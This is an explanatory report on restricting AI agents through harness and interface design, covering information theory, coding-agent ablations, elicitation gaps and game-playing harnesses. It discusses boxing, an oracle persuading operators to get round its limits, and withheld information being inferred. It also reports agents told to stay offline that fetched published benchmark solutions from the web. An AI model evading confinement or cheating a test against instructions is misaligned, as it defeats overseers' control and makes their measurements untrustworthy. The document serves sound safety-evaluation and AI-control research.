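# Limiting what AI agents can do through the design of their interfaces

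## What it means to limit an agent through its interface

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or something stops it. The model itself only turns input into output, so a surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, shows it observations, carries out its chosen actions and manages its memory. The observations, actions and memory together form the agent's interface, which is its only way to learn about the world or change it.

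Developers design interfaces mainly to make agents more useful, but the same design choices can also limit what agents can do. A harness can leave out a tool, strip a field from a database query, or present a page in a format the model reads poorly. These restrictions appeal to people who work on safety because they don't require changing the model or trusting its intentions. However, a more capable model may manage without whatever the interface withholds. Interface design is useful as a safety measure only if some restrictions still work on more capable models, and it helps to know in advance which ones will.

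### The loop and the three things an interface fixes

In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness with six parts. One part turns raw signals, such as terminal output or screenshots, into observations. Another, the context manager, selects what enters the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. The rest are a control loop that schedules steps, an interface that turns the model's output into executed operations, a store for history and files, and a layer of checks such as tests and permission gates. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) give the harness nearly the same duties and treat a single model call with no outside action as the degenerate case of an agent.

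Limiting an agent through its interface mostly means restricting what it sees, what it can do and what it keeps. For example, a permission gate puts a condition on an action, and a context manager that drops old messages restricts the record the agent keeps.

When an agent is given a failing test to fix, the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to open a file. The harness checks the request, opens the file, perhaps cuts the contents to the first hundred lines, adds them to the record and sends the record back to the model, which then produces its next request. A designer can intervene at each of these points. A tool can be missing from the list, the relevant line can fall after the cut, or the harness can drop the file's contents from the record ten steps later.

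People easily overlook the record because they expect a conversation partner to remember. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the programming interface to Claude models is stateless, so the harness has to send all past actions, tool descriptions and instructions again at every turn. The model has no access to anything the harness omits. How useful a record is also depends on the model. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for hard-to-find facts, Anthropic let three models summarise their own past work when space ran short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large a budget it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same set-up.

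*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an interface as a pair of finite sets, A for actions and O for observations, each with at least two members. A history h is an alternating sequence of actions and observations. An agent is a function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns a probability for each action in A. The environment is a function that takes a history ending in an action and returns a probability for each observation in O. The agent in this definition can use the entire history, but a language model has only the record that its harness resends. In practice, the definition therefore needs a third element, a map r from histories to records. The agent then chooses an action based on r(h), and a designer can restrict A, O or r.

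### Affordances, presentation limits and access limits

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A branch, for example, offers a place to perch to a bird but not to a horse. Donald Norman brought the word into design in *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988) and shifted the focus to whether users can tell which actions an object permits. For example, people can go through a door that opens only when pushed, but a handle that looks made for pulling makes it hard to tell how. In work on AI agents, an affordance is an action that a given environment makes available to a given agent.

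Agre and Horswill observe in *Lifeworld Analysis* that agents with different senses and repertoires of action face different task environments, even when their physical surroundings and goals are identical. In their example, the cupboards and window sills of a kitchen mean different things to a person and a cat. Two language models behind the same harness can also face different task environments. An environment's legibility for a particular agent is how easily that agent extracts what it needs from the way the environment appears.

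A designer can restrict an agent in two ways that look alike to an observer. A presentation limit makes information or an action harder to use but leaves it within reach, as when the one relevant line is in a log of fifty thousand, or a command has an obscure name and no documentation. An access limit removes the information or action entirely, as when a database column is deleted or there is no network connection. The agent then cannot recover it through the same interface, however well it reads or plans.

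Economists have long made a similar distinction for people, between removing options and changing how they are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call the second a nudge. A canteen can nudge people by putting fruit at eye level, but banning cake isn't a nudge because it removes an option. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents and keeps the condition that every option stays open.

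Classifying a real restriction as an access limit or a presentation limit takes care, because an agent's actions affect what it observes later. If a harness doesn't show the agent a password but lets it open a file containing it, the omission is only a mild presentation limit. Similarly, an agent without a "delete" tool can still delete things if the harness gives it a command line. To establish an access limit, the designer has to check every sequence of actions that remains available, which gets harder as the tools become more general.

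### A worse view never helps an ideal agent

How much a presentation limit reduces an agent's performance depends on the agent. The simplest case is an ideal agent, which has unlimited time to compute, knows the probabilities involved, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. What could such an agent gain or lose if the harness altered its observations?

Decision theorists describe a source of observations as a channel, a table that gives the probability of each observation for each possible state of the world. In the notation of Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, a channel κ₁ is a garbling of a channel κ₂ if

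κ₁ = λ · κ₂

where λ is another table of probabilities, which turns outputs of κ₂ into outputs of κ₁. In words: someone who sees only the output of κ₂, and has no other contact with the world, could manufacture the output of κ₁ from it. When a harness cuts a file short, blurs a screenshot or summarises a log, it garbles.

Blackwell's theorem, named after the statistician David Blackwell, is that κ₁ is a garbling of κ₂ exactly when an ideal agent does at least as well with κ₂ as with κ₁ in every decision problem, whatever the payoffs and prior probabilities. One direction is easy to prove. An agent with the clear observation can garble it by running it through λ and then do whatever it would have done with the garbled version, so it can always do at least as well as an agent that sees only the garbled version. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this direction for any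 finite number of states. The converse, that κ₁ must be a garbling of κ₂ if κ₂ is at least as good in every decision problem, is harder, and the 1951 paper proves it only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gives a new proof of the equivalence that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Only the easy half matters for limiting agents. It implies that a reversible re-encoding, such as a translation into code or a consistent renaming of every file, makes no difference to an ideal agent, because each version is a garbling of the other. It also implies that an ideal agent never gains from seeing less. Nor does it gain from remembering less, since the record r(h) is a garbling of the history h.

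The theorem applies to changes in what a sensor reports, but not to changes in what it observes. Rauh and colleagues give an example with two states in which a sensor reports one state perfectly and misreports the other a tenth of the time. Swapping the two states before the sensor reads them moves the errors to the state where they do less damage and raises the agent's expected payoff from 1.4 to 1.45. So a designer might help even an ideal agent by pointing a tool at something else, though never by editing what the tool returns. The theorem also assumes that the world does not react to what the agent knows. That assumption can fail in a negotiation, where knowing less sometimes helps the agent.

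The rule often fails for actual agents. One coding agent did better when its harness showed it less of each file. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 filter the output of its tools before reading it, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. An ideal agent would have gained nothing from either change because it could have skipped the irrelevant text with no effort, but such text makes language models perform worse.

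### Information that a limited agent can use

Claude Shannon's information theory has no place for that price. The Shannon information between an observation and a fact measures how far the observation reduces uncertainty about the fact, for a reader who can carry out any computation at all. By this measure an intercepted message in a breakable cipher is as informative as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and change the definition so that the reader's abilities enter into it:

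I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

X is the observation and Y is what the agent needs to know, for instance which file contains the bug. V is a set of predictors, one for each way the agent can turn an observation into a forecast. Each predictor f takes an observation x and returns a probability for every possible value of Y, and f[x](y) is the probability it gives to the value y. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty observation.

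H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after the agent has seen X. A predictor's surprise in a single case is −log₂ f[x](y), which is zero if it gave the true answer probability 1 and one bit if it gave it probability 1/2. The predictor's score is its average surprise over all cases, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest score of any predictor in V (strictly, the greatest lower bound on the scores). H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the agent sees nothing. Subtracting H_V(Y|X) from H_V(Y|∅) gives I_V(X→Y), the usable information in X about Y for an agent with the abilities V. Xu and colleagues add a technical condition called optional ignorance, which requires that the agent be able to ignore what it sees and still make any forecast it could have made by using it. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

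Re-encoding a message can change how much usable information it contains. Let t be the operation that decrypts a message. Since t is reversible, X and t(X) have the same Shannon information about Y. But if V contains predictors that can read ordinary language and none that can break ciphers, then I_V(X→Y) is close to zero and I_V(t(X)→Y) is large. Processing cannot add Shannon information about Y, a result known as the data processing inequality. The inequality fails for usable information, so a harness can create usable information by reformatting a page the agent already had, or destroy it by scrambling the page.

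As models improve and V grows, both uncertainties fall or stay the same, because the larger set still contains all the old predictors. The difference between them, which is the usable information, can rise or fall. Suppose there are two doors, the left one is correct 90% of the time, and a plain sign always points to the correct one. An agent that can forecast only "certainly left", "certainly right" or "fifty-fifty" has one bit of uncertainty without the sign, because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, so it has to forecast fifty-fifty. With the sign it has no uncertainty, so the sign is worth one bit. A better agent that can also forecast "90% left" has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty without the sign, so for that agent the sign is worth 0.47 bits. When V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information, and a reversible re-encoding doesn't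 change it.

No real agent reaches that extreme, and some codes cannot be broken in practice. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related theory for observers with limited computing time, in which the same object can look random to one observer and structured to another. Its clearest case is a strong pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from coin flips without the secret seed. Good encryption with the key out of reach is therefore formally a presentation limit, because all the information is there, but it works as an access limit against any agent that anyone can build. A cluttered page or a badly named command gives no comparable protection. Encryption's protection rests on the belief that the code is hard to break, and AI systems have begun to test such beliefs.

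Researchers can estimate usable information by training models. Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each of more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. They then trained a smaller open model to predict those decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without. The difference between the two sets of predictions estimates how much the text reveals to one machine about what another will decide. This estimate rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest increase possible, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational, so they don't show how many sellers intended to make their listings more legible to machines. Still, the result makes it plausible that a page's legibility to machines can change without people noticing. A site owner who wants to keep agents out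 has the opposite goal of reducing the information machines can use without reducing what people can use.

The definition refers to the best predictor in V, so when V stands for a real agent, it measures what an agent of that kind could extract after suitable training or instruction. That may be well above what the agent extracts at its first attempt. V also describes the model together with its harness. A model that cannot break a simple cipher by reasoning alone may write a ten-line program that does, if the harness lets it run programs, so adding that tool enlarges V without changing the model. Safety evaluators try to get a model's best performance out of it, which they call elicitation. If a model fails a test behind a presentation limit, the result applies only to that model in that harness, and someone else may put the same model in a better one.

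### Eight doors

A small example puts numbers on all this. An agent faces eight doors, of which exactly one is right, each with equal probability. It may open one door, once. On the wall there may be a sign with the number of the right door in plain figures, or a sign with the number in code, or no sign. One agent can decode and another cannot; both can read plain figures. The code is new to the second agent, and a single attempt gives it no chance to learn by trial and error. Their chances of opening the right door are these:

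| Sign | Agent that can decode | Agent that cannot decode |
|---|---|---|
| In plain figures | 1 | 1 |
| In code | 1 | 1/8 |
| Missing | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Without a sign, the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The plain sign removes all of it for both agents. The coded sign also carries 3 bits in Shannon's sense, because each code word belongs to exactly one door. The decoder's set V contains a predictor that gives the right door probability 1, so its remaining uncertainty is 0 and the usable information is 3 bits. Each of the other agent's predictors gives the same forecast for every code word. The best such forecast is 1/8 for every door, which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty, so the usable information is zero.

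Most agents fall somewhere between these two. An agent that can only work out whether the right door is in the first four or the last four gets 1 bit from the coded sign and succeeds a quarter of the time. One that gets 2 bits succeeds half the time. As models improve, the success rate with the coded sign rises from 1/8 to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1, even though the sign hasn't changed. With no sign, it stays at 1/8.

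Now the designer removes "open door 8" from the set of actions. The agent that can decode the sign still knows which door is right, but one time in eight it is door 8, which the agent cannot open. Its success rate is 7/8, whether the sign is in plain figures or in code, and no further skill can raise it. With k doors left, the highest possible success rate is k/8. The agent that cannot decode the sign still has a 1/8 chance of success when it picks one of the seven remaining doors at random. Removing the action lowers the success rate most for the agent that could have made the best use of it, as a safety measure should.

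A ceiling of 7/8 is not much of a restriction because the designer removed a door without knowing which one led to harm. If the designer knows that door 8 leads to harm, removing it reduces the chance that the agent opens it to zero, but the agent can no longer do any legitimate work behind that door. How well an access limit of this kind works depends on how well the designer knows where the danger lies, and it blocks little useful work only where dangerous and useful actions are different actions.

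### Boxing and stunting

Proposals to confine an AI by limiting its channels to the outside world are older than language-model agents. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. Its answers go to people, who can take actions the system cannot, so an oracle could get around its limits by persuading its operator to carry out a plan.

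Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts such measures into types, two of which concern the interface. Boxing confines a system so that it can affect the outside world only through restricted channels. In the terms used here, it is an access limit, mostly on actions. A sandbox that keeps a coding agent's programs off the network is a modest present-day version. Stunting limits a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. Withholding information removes the sign from the wall, while slower hardware or less memory shrinks V, the range of computations the agent can perform. A coded sign keeps its effect as long as V stays small, but few developers will want to keep it small, since the same abilities make the system worth running. Bostrom noted that a system stunted enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful.

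These proposals assumed that the system might work against the people who run it. The field of AI control has adopted that assumption and studies safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developers.

Bostrom also pointed out that a very capable system may infer a great deal from very little, which is another weakness of withholding information. In the example, the missing sign limits every agent to 1/8 only because nothing else in the room is connected with the right door. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is zero for every V when the observation and the fact are statistically independent, and a designer who relies on a missing sign is relying on that independence. Scuff marks in front of one door would break that independence. A weak agent would not use them, so a designer who tested with that agent would measure 1/8 and wrongly believe that the information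 was gone.

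## Coding agents with a custom interface and with a plain command line

Much of the evidence on interface design comes from coding agents, because a program's own tests can show whether an agent has succeeded. In early 2024, these agents usually worked through a shell, the plain command line where programmers type instructions. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) thought language models needed something better suited to them, so they wrote a small set of commands, described in *SWE-agent*. They called this an agent-computer interface, meaning the commands an agent may issue and the form in which it receives the results.

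These commands ran on top of a Linux shell, and the agent could still use ordinary shell commands. An agent with only the shell could therefore open the same files and run the same programs, so any limit it faced was only in how the interface presented them.

### How SWE-agent works

Yang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem to fix, and it succeeds if the relevant tests pass after its changes.

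The agent has three commands for finding code. One looks for files by name, and the other two look for text, either in one file or in a whole directory. Each gives a short summary of up to 50 matches. If there are more, the agent sees none of them and gets a suggestion to narrow its query.

The file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time. It also shows the file's name, its length, and the number of lines above and below the window. The agent can scroll or jump to a particular line.

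The edit command takes a first line, a last line and new text, and replaces everything between the two lines in one step. The viewer then shows the changed passage. With ordinary shell commands, the agent would have to rewrite the whole file or use a tool such as sed, which is clumsy for multi-line changes and gives no feedback. SWE-agent also runs each edit through a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes such as wrong indentation. If an edit would introduce a serious error, the harness discards it, shows the agent the error and the passage before and after the edit, and prompts it to try again.

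The harness also trims the record by cutting all but the last five results to a single line each, while keeping the agent's reasoning and commands. This leaves room for more steps and removes outdated views of files that the agent has since changed.

### What the interface was worth in 2024

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of SWE-bench. The best earlier system had solved 3.8% with Claude 3 Opus, but only 1.31% with GPT-4 Turbo. In that system, a search program picked out files that shared words with the problem description, and the model wrote a fix in a single attempt without running anything. SWE-agent's improvement therefore includes the benefit of working in a loop, which any agent would have.

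The comparison with a shell-only agent is more informative. Yang and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. They reported a gain of 10.7 percentage points for SWE-agent in one place and scores of 18.0% against 11.0% in another. These figures differ because they use different baselines. The shell-only agent solved 11.0% of tasks when its instructions included a demonstration, a worked example of a solved task, and 7.33% when they did not. SWE-agent solved 18.0% with a demonstration and 16.3% without one. The 10.7-point gain compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to the shell-only agent without one. The gain is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does.

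Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time, a procedure known as ablation:

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history of results | 15.0% |

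A three-point difference on 300 tasks is nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance. The larger ones are less likely to be, and the transcripts suggest how some of them arose. In just over half of its runs on the full benchmark, SWE-agent made at least one edit that failed the syntax check. An agent about to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid edit, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. Without the check, an invalid edit stays in the file and the agent builds on it.

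The one-at-a-time search imitated editors such as Vim and VSCode, which let people step through matches. A person would give up after a few matches, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every one until it ran short of budget or room in its context window. It did worse with this search than with no search commands at all.

The viewer result is the oddest, since an ideal agent would have lost nothing by seeing the whole file if reading were free. But Yang and colleagues stopped each run at $4, and the harness sent recent results to the model again at every turn. Even for an ideal agent, a file of three thousand lines could therefore use up money that would have paid for several more steps.

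The extra lines may also have distracted GPT-4 Turbo, so that it got less usable information from the whole file than from the window. The ablation does not separate this effect from the burden of reading them. Too small a window also hurt performance, presumably because the agent had to scroll more and saw code without its surroundings. The best window size depended on GPT-4 Turbo as much as on the files, and a designer could have limited that model by showing it more of each file.

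### The plain shell catches up

In July 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, whose core agent is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux shell. The agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by human reviewers, and the project's page for version 2.3.0 gives a score above 74%. The developers wrote that they had put a lot of emphasis on special interfaces in 2024, but that with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all to build a useful agent". The maintainers of SWE-bench now use mini-SWE-agent to compare models on equal terms.

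A strong model can achieve these scores without the special commands. It is unclear whether the commands still help, because the models and the task set both changed after 2024. Testing this would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without the commands.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, nearly repeated the old ablations on a current model, Claude Opus 5. They removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, in one test and the shell in another. In a third, they used a release from a year earlier. The model normally solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and none of the three changes moved its score by more than one task. In the old ablations, removing the edit command lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 7.7 points.

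### One model in several harnesses

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, made a similar comparison in February 2026. It usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. People had asked whether METR was underrating models by running them in its own general-purpose harnesses. One of these, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. Another, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

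METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and compared the time horizons with those from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. It then resampled the results to see how often each product beat METR's harness. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything it did slightly worse. METR warned that its adaptations of the two products were still rough and that a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might do better there. The products are also designed for use with a person present, and at the end of many runs GPT-5 offered further help even though there was no user.

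Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists several models both in their developer's harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own. These are the pairs on version 2.1:

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
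| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the gap for Fable 5 is weak evidence by itself. But all four Claude and GPT models did better in their developer's harness, which makes a real advantage of a few points plausible. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did much worse in Google's harness. The gap did not narrow steadily from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.

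*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a study by Vats and Golev at the ICML machine-learning conference, also looked at costs. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. The same model's pass rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and all but the largest difference could have been due to chance. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, and that users pay for) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

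None of these comparisons measured how much the scores would change if the same harness were run again. Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product, and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode, so Claude Code may be a couple of points ahead there.

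Other results from late 2026 are similar. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an analysis of 642 tasks, the choice of task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests, where each change builds on the last. With each of four models, mini-SWE-agent completed at least as many chains as any of three richer harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the four models, had a completion rate up to 29 points lower in the richer harnesses and broke working code more often. A richer interface therefore does not always help a weak model, although extra tools did help one in 2024.

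### What a poor interface still costs

The difference in token use between custom and plain interfaces has shrunk less than the difference in scores. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest for Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. Part of the difference comes from text that the harness sends at every step. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions come to about 16,600 tokens, and mini-SWE-agent's to about 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, because it took 141 steps per task there and 104 in Claude Code.

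An interface that wastes tokens can stop an agent with a fixed budget, but it only raises costs for an operator who is willing to pay for more. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows that this kind of limit can be easy to remove. Lewis ran one model in two versions of a harness, with a context window of 20,480 tokens. In the plain version, the record grew until it filled the window, and the run ended. The other version shortened old results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself. The plain version solved 43 of 169 tasks, and the other solved 72. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions scored about the same.

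SWE-agent's trimmed history had served a similar purpose. Models with larger context windows need trimming less, although long tasks can fill any window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) also found that managing the history mattered most when context space was limited. It found that ready-made tools helped models that were poor at using bash, while models that were good at it did better, and at lower cost, with bash alone.

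### Large gaps that remain

One counterexample comes from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The benchmark's developers had built a harness called CORE-Agent to compare models fairly. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. After the developers corrected grading mistakes, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

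The 36-point difference on 45 tasks is far larger than the differences Liu and Han saw between repeat runs. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also did better in Claude Code, by 14 and 18 points. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse there, but with so few tasks, that could be chance. The developers guessed that Opus 4.5 did better either because Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. If the second guess is right, an unchanged harness can start to hurt performance as models improve.

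Some gaps come from faults in the harness. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), where agents write and update software tests, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 77.5% of tasks in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-agent. But 14.1% of its attempts in SWE-agent ended in a harness failure, which is more than the 11.4-point gap. SWE-agent, the custom interface from 2024, was now the one that didn't fit the model. Liu and Han found a similar fault in OpenCode, where Qwen3.8-27B was 8 to 9 points behind. Some of the model's answers hit a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

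Faults like these limit what an agent achieves, but they would make a poor safety measure. Nobody can predict which model they will affect, and a small repair to the harness may remove them.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general case that the gap will last. They ran three models, each in three harnesses, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness had wordy tool descriptions and no means of recovering from errors. The fullest compressed the record of the session, retried failed actions, checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Switching from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas switching models within one harness changed them by 2.5 to 5.

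Zhang and colleagues had picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard, so it isn't surprising that the model had a small effect. The effect of the harness is harder to reconcile with the results of Liu and Han, who used tasks from the same benchmark. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps and Liu and Han allowed 300, and wasting steps hurts an agent's performance more under the lower limit.

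Zhang and colleagues also answer the objection that better models will make the harness unimportant. They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but what happens after a mistake depends on the harness. This is their stronger argument, though a strong model with a shell can often read an error message and recover without help. They add that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved, but this is weak evidence because developers may add parts that no longer help. Liu and Han cite a test in which 35 successive releases of one harness brought a fixed model no significant gain and nearly doubled its token use.

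### The elicitation gap

These differences matter to safety evaluators because their elicitation may fall short of a model's best performance. They call the shortfall the elicitation gap. If B(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, the gap for an evaluator who uses harness H₀ is

max_H B(M, H) − B(M, H₀)

where the maximum runs over every harness that someone might use. Nobody can try them all, so any measured gap is a minimum. For Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, an evaluator who stopped at CORE-Agent would have been at least 36 points short.

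In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested whether the gap shrinks as models improve. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a plain ReAct loop, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Before collecting data, he predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness.

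On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank as Anthropic's models got stronger, as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with Opus scoring 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concluded that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

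The 28-point gap should be discounted somewhat. The ReAct loop had different tools from the other two harnesses, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the tools. The other two harnesses had identical tools and gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, which makes the tools a likely cause of the gap. The figure also excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. If those count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Starace also ran every model with its extended reasoning switched off, which may have made an outside planner more useful than usual.

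Still, his conclusion is modest, and later work supports it. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent across several generations of models. On SWE-bench Pro, where most fixes touch a few functions, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6.00 points to 2.67 as Qwen models improved. On ProgramBench, where the way of working is less settled, only the latest models gained more from OpenCode. A harness can't do much for a model that would fail anyway. As models improve, the choice of harness may matter less on familiar tasks and more on harder ones that models have only just become able to do.

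The gap between harnesses can also narrow outside coding. *EverydayBench* (2026) has 77 everyday digital tasks, such as looking things up and making plans. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.5% of them in Codex and between 13% and 22% in three other harnesses, with Qwen Code the lowest at 13%. Codex led Qwen Code by 19.5 points with GPT-5.6 Luna, but by 6.5 points with GPT-6 Sol.

Evaluators checking for a new dangerous ability usually use tasks at the edge of what models can do, where a single harness is least reliable. Running a second harness is a small amount of work compared with the consequences of missing the ability.

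### Taking away the shell or the network

The gaps so far are mostly between agents that could reach the same things by different routes. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) also tested agents that had no shell. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, they gave one version of an agent only bash and another only a catalogue of 60 specific tools for files and office services. With bash, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.1%. With the catalogue, they scored 44.9% and 45.3%. Agents given both did not score detectably higher than agents given only bash.

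To test whether some of the loss came from having to call tools one at a time, Mak and colleagues let the models write small programs that combined the catalogue's tools, still without a shell. Opus 4.8's score rose to 52.9%, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 45.1%. Many of these programs failed, so difficulty using the tools may explain part of the remaining gap, but the catalogue's missing capabilities probably explain some of it too. On a second benchmark, which covered banking, consulting and legal work, the models scored only 5 to 7 points higher with bash. On both benchmarks the restriction hindered legitimate office tasks, so a company that chooses a fixed catalogue for security gets an agent that completes less of its work.

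In Liu and Han's early runs, the prompt told agents to stay offline, but they could still use the web, and the solutions to SWE-bench tasks are published on GitHub. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the solution in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the scores from those runs. They then enforced the offline rule by restricting the network, so that an agent could reach little beyond the model and a store of software packages.

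## Games seen through different software

A coding agent works on text, but a video game is a picture, so whoever builds the harness has to decide whether the model receives raw pixels, an image with labels, or a written list of what is on the screen. The builder also decides how much of a long game the model can remember. Between early 2025 and late 2026, leading models became able to play without the labels, but a harness that discarded their memory could still ruin their play.

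### Pokémon with labels and a text map

*Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue* are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, beats eight gym leaders for their badges and then faces a final group of champions. Early in 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at *Red*. In March, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, started a similar stream of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Blue*.

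At each step, Claude and Gemini both received a screenshot and facts that the harness read from the game's memory. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) describe the differences in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. Claude received its location, the state of its team and the tiles it could walk on. It could call a pathfinder and keep notes in files. Gemini received the positions of objects and the properties of the tiles around it, including whether it could walk on them. It could run code, put markers on a map and call a pathfinder of its own. Zhang's harness also gave Gemini a small text map.

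Gemini's pathfinder was more helpful than Claude's. Claude's could move the player only to a spot on the current screen, so Claude had to work out itself how to get around a long wall. Gemini's was a second copy of Gemini with its own instructions, and it found routes of up to 150 actions. Another copy solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders across a cave.

Gemini finished the game in May 2025 after 813 hours, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model. Zhang had changed the harness whenever Gemini ran into difficulties. He then ran the game again with a fixed harness and a slightly newer version of the model, which finished in 406.5 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used 35,000 actions to complete a small part of Red. Karten and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from such runs whether the model or the harness deserved the credit.

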